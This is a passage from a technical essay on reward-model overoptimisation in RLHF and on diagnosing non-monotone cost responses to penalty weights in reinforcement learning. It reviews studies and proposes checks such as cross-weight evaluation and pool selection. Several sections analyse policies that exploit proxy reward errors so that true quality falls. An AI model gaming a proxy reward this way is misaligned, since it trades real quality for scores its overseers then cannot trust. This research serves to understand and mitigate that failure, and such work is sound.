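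Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of overoptimisation with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

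R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, R is 1.00 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 at d = 2.72 and falls to 0.98 at d = 5. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it is sensitive to b. Reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.48, which raises the KL divergence there from 7.4 to 20. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

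Most of these curves came from runs without a KL penalty, so they show how the gold score changed during training. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached. A larger coefficient had the same effect as stopping training earlier. If that holds, lowering the coefficient moves the final policy further along the same curve, so the gold score should rise and then fall.

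The penalised runs had higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence. An exact optimum has the highest possible proxy score at its KL divergence, so these runs were closer to optimal. Their gold scores were not measurably higher, however, so better optimisation would not have fixed the problem. Lambert disagrees, stating that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so both claims could be right in different setups.

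Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that every gain of 2 in the proxy brings an average gain of 1 in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never declines. A decline requires errors with a different distribution, or a proxy that scores particular kinds of responses wrongly.

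### Where reward models go wrong

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found evidence for the second explanation. They sorted the responses from PPO training by whether they contained words that were very unlikely given the reward model's training data, then checked how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on whether a response was better than the original model's. In three runs with different random seeds, the two agreed on 72% to 76% of the responses without such words, but only 58% to 62% of the responses with them, where guessing would give 50%. The share of responses with such words grew during training.

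Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, gives the lowest possible value to any word whose estimated probability in the reward model's training data is below a small threshold, usually 1 in 10,000. It leaves the immediate rewards for other words unchanged. They compared it with ordinary KL penalties at several coefficients. The gold score rose consistently only near the original model with the KL penalties, but continued to do so at much larger KL divergences with the new method. A KL penalty discourages all changes from the original model, including those the reward model can judge accurately.

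The gold model in this experiment was a language model with 8 billion parameters. In a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and summarised its verdicts as Elo ratings, a scale originally used in chess.

| Training steps | PPO rating | Behaviour-supported rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,178 | 1,178 |
| 79 | 1,182 | 1,225 |
| 158 | 1,164 | 1,254 |

The proxy score rose throughout for both methods. Dai and colleagues call PPO's later decline severe, but the model at step 158 still won 47% of its comparisons with the model at step 79. The difference could be partly noise. The test also tracked changes over training without varying the KL coefficient.

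Quality can also rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than they support the exact formula.

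### How far can the data support optimisation?

The best KL coefficient also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the achievable gain in quality depends on both the KL divergence K and the number M of comparisons in the preference data. In their simplified model, responses have independent, normally distributed qualities, and the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

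√min(log M, K).

When K is small, the constraint on KL divergence limits the gain. Once K exceeds about log M, the data limits the gain instead, and moving further from the original model cannot raise that limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by picking the best of several responses or by shifting probability towards responses with high proxy scores. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the data.

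Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M only from 10.3 to 12.6, so the ceiling on the gain rises by about 11% and the KL divergence worth using grows by about 2.3. A coefficient that is too low for the smaller dataset may therefore suit the larger one, and a researcher who changes the dataset size and the coefficient together cannot attribute a fall in quality to the coefficient alone.

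The formula gives an upper limit, so by itself it predicts that quality will level off, not fall. For quality to fall, the proxy must also give high scores to some poor responses, like the nonsense in the earlier example.

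## How can a researcher identify the cause and restore an orderly response?

Evaluation mismatches, seed noise and poor training can all produce a plot in which cost rises with its penalty, but each needs a different remedy. A researcher can rule out several causes without training a new agent on the full task, so those checks should come first.

### Check the measurement, then the seeds

A researcher can first measure the discounted cost under training conditions. If the reversal disappears, the original test conditions caused it, and more training would not help. Restoring the training conditions (dynamics, starting states, action sampling, discounting) one at a time helps show which ones matter. An orderly result under training conditions does not prove that the policies are good.

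The reward code can also break the prediction, for example by clipping the combined reward or rescaling the cost differently in each run. A researcher can test for this directly on a small version of the task, such as a grid with a few hundred states, where an exact algorithm can find the best policy at every λ. If the cost of that policy rises with λ, either the objective or the measurement violates the theorem's conditions.

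The researcher can then train the deep agent on the same grid and measure its true suboptimality gap. If the response reverses there too, the researcher can study the failure with little compute. If it does not, the cause remains unknown, because shrinking the task may have removed the exploration difficulty or approximation errors that caused the original reversal.

To test whether seed noise caused the rise, the researcher needs new runs at the same two weights, analysed separately from the old ones. The researcher noticed this pair because its cost rose, so the rise in the original data is biased upward. In the earlier example, the true cost falls by 10 at each of 24 steps, and the standard error of each difference is 18. The largest apparent rise in a sweep would typically be about 25, but new seeds at those two weights would show a fall of 10 on average.

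### Score every policy at every weight

If the reversal survives, the next step is to score each learned policy at every weight in the sweep, not only the one used to train it. This requires no extra episodes for each weight, because once the researcher has estimated a policy's J_r and J_c, its score at any λ is J_r − λJ_c.

Suppose training produced policy B at λ = 0.5 and policy A at λ = 0.7, as in the first example of a reversal.

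| Policy | Trained at | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Each policy loses by 0.5 at the weight where it trained, so both runs are suboptimal by at least 0.5.

When the scores are exact, such a table reveals every reversal. The two margins add up to the difference between the weights times the rise in cost, here 0.2 × 5 = 1, so at least one policy must score lower than the other at the weight it was trained with. The table also shows how much each run contributes to this total, which is all the ε-bound gives.

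The table can also show failures that cause no reversal. In Spoor and colleagues' Ant task, agents trained at λ = 1.28 score about −2,603 when evaluated at that value, while agents trained at λ = 0.61 score about 3,375 there. The effective penalty is uncertain because the study rescaled costs during training, but it would have to exceed about 13 to change the ranking.

A policy that scores highest at its own weight may still be far from optimal, because the table compares it only with the other trained policies. If every run had returned C, the table would show no failures.

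### Choose from a shared pool

The researcher can also use the same table to correct the reversal, by choosing the policy from the whole pool that scores highest at each weight, regardless of the weight it was trained at. In the example, this selects A at λ = 0.5 and B at λ = 0.7, so cost no longer rises with λ but falls from 8 to 3.

If the best policy at each weight λ is chosen from the same fixed pool, cost cannot rise as λ increases. Let p₁ and p₂ be the policies chosen at λ₁ < λ₂. Both were available at both weights, and each was the best choice at its own weight, so the proof of the monotone prediction applies with the pool as the set of allowed policies. The policies can be poor, because the proof only requires that the choice among them be exact.

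The researcher must choose from the same pool of policies at every weight. Suppose training gives B at λ = 0.3, B at 0.4 and A at 0.5, and the researcher considers only policies trained at the same or a neighbouring weight. The researcher then chooses B at 0.3, because A is not available, but A at 0.4, so cost rises from 3 to 8. If all the policies are available at every weight, the researcher chooses A at all three.

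Pool selection also works for a preference-conditioned policy. In the earlier example of an agent that gives each of two users the outcome the other wants, passing the agent weights of (0.1, 0.9) when a user asks for (0.9, 0.1) would raise that user's score from 1 to 9. The expected utility measure discussed by de las Heras Molins and colleagues already assumes this kind of selection, so it describes the agent after the repair rather than as trained.

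In practice the scores are estimates. If the researcher uses the same estimates of J_r and J_c at every weight, the estimated cost of the chosen policies can never rise, whatever the true costs are. A monotone plot of those estimates is therefore no evidence of success. But if no cost estimate is off by more than δ, the true cost can rise by at most 2δ, however close the weights are:

J_c(p₂) ≤ estimate(p₂) + δ ≤ estimate(p₁) + δ ≤ J_c(p₁) + 2δ

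Running a separate evaluation for each weight removes this protection. If each score can be wrong by up to 0.05, the chosen policy can be up to 0.1 worse than the best in the pool. With weights 0.02 apart, the ε-bound then allows a rise of up to 10.

Selection also favours policies whose scores are too high by chance. Among 250 equally good policies, the highest estimate will be on average about 2.8 standard errors above their true score. The researcher should therefore evaluate the chosen policies again on new episodes. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 400 episodes per policy would add only about 1% to the 35 million steps that Spoor and colleagues used for each training run.

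The resulting curve describes the best policies found across all runs, so a designer cannot use it to predict the outcome of a single new run at a given weight.

### Find out why a run fell short

Cross-weight evaluation can show that a run is poor, but not why. To test a possible cause, the researcher can change one part of training at both weights, with several seeds, and check whether each policy scores higher under the weight it was trained with. It is weaker evidence if the reversal merely disappears, because almost any change, including a new seed, can remove it when two policies are nearly tied.

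To test whether approximation error is the cause, the researcher can use a larger network or update the critic more often. Higher scores would suggest that approximation errors mattered, but a better critic also changes the agent's behaviour and so the data it collects. A cleaner test is to keep the trained policy fixed and check its critic. The researcher starts from states where the two learned policies disagree, forces each action in turn, lets the policy continue, and compares the average returns with the critic's estimates. In the earlier example of critic error, this would show that the critic overrates the costlier action and underrates the other. The test has to include actions the policy never takes, because the errors in Young and Sutton's examples were only in those actions.

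**Entropy.** If the effective temperature changes with λ, the researcher can hold it constant and train again. Adding the entropy bonus to the score table may show sooner whether temperature is the cause. In the earlier example with one good and one bad action, the effective temperature rose from 1 to 2 as λ rose from 0 to 1. With the bonus included, each policy scores higher than the other at the λ it was trained on, by 3.05 to 3.01 at λ = 0 and by 3.25 to 3.19 at λ = 1. Neither run failed, and the change in temperature explains the higher cost. Removing the bonus is a less clean test because the bonus also helps the agent explore.

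**Exploration.** The researcher can train at both weights on the same stored experience, recording reward and cost separately so that any λ can be applied later. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) reuses experience this way, training one network on stored steps under many sampled weights. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds similar relabelling to a method that had used each step only with the weights in effect when the agent collected it.

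In the two-route example, one run per weight produced a reversal 56% of the time. If the two runs shared their data and each learned the best route in it, a reversal could not occur, because the data would include the safe route for both runs (86% of the time) or for neither. The researcher should keep the total amount of data per run the same, so that extra data cannot explain any improvement. If the reversal remains, exploration could still be the cause, because the shared data may also lack the better outcome.

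If upward and downward sweeps of λ give different results at the same value, the policy depends on its training history, an effect called hysteresis. Each run in a sweep inherits the previous run's network and, in many algorithms, its stored experience. Two further runs, which need equal amounts of training, can separate the effects of the network and the experience. One gives the old experience to a fresh network, as Nikishin and colleagues did, and the other keeps the old network but discards its experience. If only the fresh network recovers, the old parameters were the problem.

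To test whether a preference-conditioned policy fails because one network serves many weights, the researcher can train a separate network at each of the two weights being compared. If these networks respond in the right order, sharing is probably the cause. The range of training weights also matters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues made language models that read the weights in their prompt easier to steer by drawing the training weights from a narrower distribution.

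A researcher can quickly test whether the network responds to the reward weights at all by changing them during an episode. When De las Heras Molins and colleagues did this in Tetris, shifting all the weight to rotating pieces, the agent soon rotated them much more often. The rewards changed after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps.

### Repairs that keep the objective

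Spacing the weights further apart makes reversals rarer without improving any policy. Longer training helps when the runs are still converging, but it does little for an agent stuck at a local optimum and can do harm, as in Mossalam and colleagues' experiment. A researcher can tell which of these is happening from the score at the training weight.

Starting each run from the policy trained at a neighbouring reward weight can pass on a good solution that a fresh run would miss. If the researcher keeps the starting policy whenever further training makes it worse, the score at the new weight cannot fall below that policy's score there. But the runs must then take place one after another, and an early mistake can persist through the whole sweep.

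Combining this with pool selection is safer. Each run starts from the pool's best policy for its weight, and the policy it produces joins the pool. When all the runs have finished, the researcher again selects the best policy in the pool for each weight. This final selection restores the order, and the extra training can improve the pool. This takes more computation, and *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that relying heavily on retraining and fine-tuning can become an enormous burden.

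### Objectives that tie rewards to preferences

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, changed the objective itself. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), fine-tunes one language model that reads the preference weights at the start of each prompt. Training combines the usual weighted reward with a penalty of

max(0, D − 0.1),

where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards, after rescaling, and the preference weights. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the penalty pulls the two rewards towards 0.7 and 0.3.

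At each update, MOC recalculates the proportions in which it combines the weighted reward and the penalty. Ideally it would make the combined gradient as short as possible, because if that gradient is not zero, a small step along it improves both parts. MOC uses an approximation that takes less computation. Since the proportions vary, the objective is no longer affine in the weights, so the monotone prediction does not apply and only experiments can show whether the response is orderly.

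He and colleagues tested each part of the objective separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column below follows from the correlations for 11 preference settings, which form 55 pairs.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and penalty | 10.905 | 0.964 | 1 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.334 | 0.564 | 12 |
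| Penalty only | 1.869 | 0.018 | 27 |

The penalty clearly helped, but alone it produced almost no order, possibly because of its tolerance. A model whose rescaled rewards were always (0.5, 0.5) would incur no penalty for any weights between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The rescaling also sets the running average of each reward to 1, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average. The penalty therefore never requires an above-average reward, which is consistent with the low hypervolume.

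In the main experiments, MOC ordered all 11 settings correctly for both reward pairs, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. Models trained separately at five settings were also in perfect order, but five settings are an easier test. MOC had clearer advantages in hypervolume (14.2 against 6.8 for the separate models on humour and helpfulness) and training compute. One model serves all the settings, and He and colleagues say that training it takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF with a single reward. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on one A6000 graphics card by training a small set of added parameters.

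These correlations do not rule out reversals in the theorem's sense. For two rewards, the study ranked outcomes by an angle that depends on the ratio of the rewards, each measured from −2. Suppose a higher weight on humour lowers the humour reward from 1 to 0.5 and the helpfulness reward from 2 to 0. The ratio shifts towards humour, so the measure counts this pair as correctly ordered even though the humour reward fell.

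A test with three rewards measured the correlation between each reward and its own weight. The average was 0.661 for MOC and 0.333 for a method that learns from examples labelled with their rewards. Even exact optima might score below 1 in this test, because the ratios between the other weights varied.

MOC also changes what a weight means. In a game called Fishwood, an agent spends 200 steps fishing or collecting wood, and each step succeeds half of the time, so the expected total is always 100 items. With a weight of 0.3 on wood and 0.7 on fish, fishing all the time scores 0.7 × 100 = 70. MOC aims for about 30 wood and 70 fish, which scores only 58. Ordinary PPO lets one item dominate, which is the exact optimum for a weighted sum, although He et al. treat it as a failure. MOC is the better choice for a user who wants wood and fish in a 3:7 ratio, and PPO is better for one who values three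 fish as much as seven pieces of wood.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach outside language models in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*. They train one policy to reach the part of the Pareto frontier (the outcomes where no component can improve without another getting worse) that matches a user's preferences. They analyse the method's convergence and controllability theoretically, and report significantly better controllability than existing methods in environments with up to six objectives. They also describe the design as memory-efficient enough to be practical for larger models.

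### When order hides poor performance

Sorting policies by cost always makes a cost curve monotone, but it can assign a bad policy to a weight. Suppose training produced A, C and a bad policy D, with a task return of 1 and a cost of 5. Assigning A to λ = 0.5, D to 0.7 and C to 2 gives costs of 8, 5 and 0, but at λ = 0.7 D scores −2.5, while A would score 4.4. Smoothing is even worse, because it changes the plot without changing any policy. A cost curve is therefore much more informative when shown with each policy's shortfall from the best known score at that weight.

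Building order into the critic can improve training, but the order has to concern the right quantity. In *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied sensors that share a limited number of radio channels. They proved that the optimal value of a given action never rises when a sensor's last received reading gets older or a channel gets worse. They enforced this pattern in the critic by restricting the signs of its parameters or by penalising estimates that moved the wrong way. With 20 sensors and 10 channels, the best version reduced the average error by 27% and took 13% longer per training episode. It also worked in two tests where the ordinary method failed to converge.

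The experiments did not vary a reward weight, and a critic can be monotone in the state without giving a monotone response to λ. Suppose λ is the price of each transmission and a critic makes these estimates for one sensor:

| λ | Age of last reading | Estimate for sending | Estimate for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.0 | −2.0 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | −4.0 | −3.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | −3.5 | −4.0 | Send |
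| 2 | 2 | −4.5 | −6.0 | Send |

At each value of λ, the penalty for sending, the critic's estimates for sending and waiting both fall as the reading gets older, as they should. Both also fall as λ rises. Yet the agent waits when λ is low and sends when it is high, so requiring the critic to be monotone in the reading's age or in λ would not prevent this reversal.

The choice depends on the difference between the two estimates, so a designer could keep the actions in order by forcing the advantage of sending to shrink as λ rises. But in some tasks this constraint would rule out the best policy. In the example with two doors, the exactly optimal first action switched from left to right and back as λ rose.
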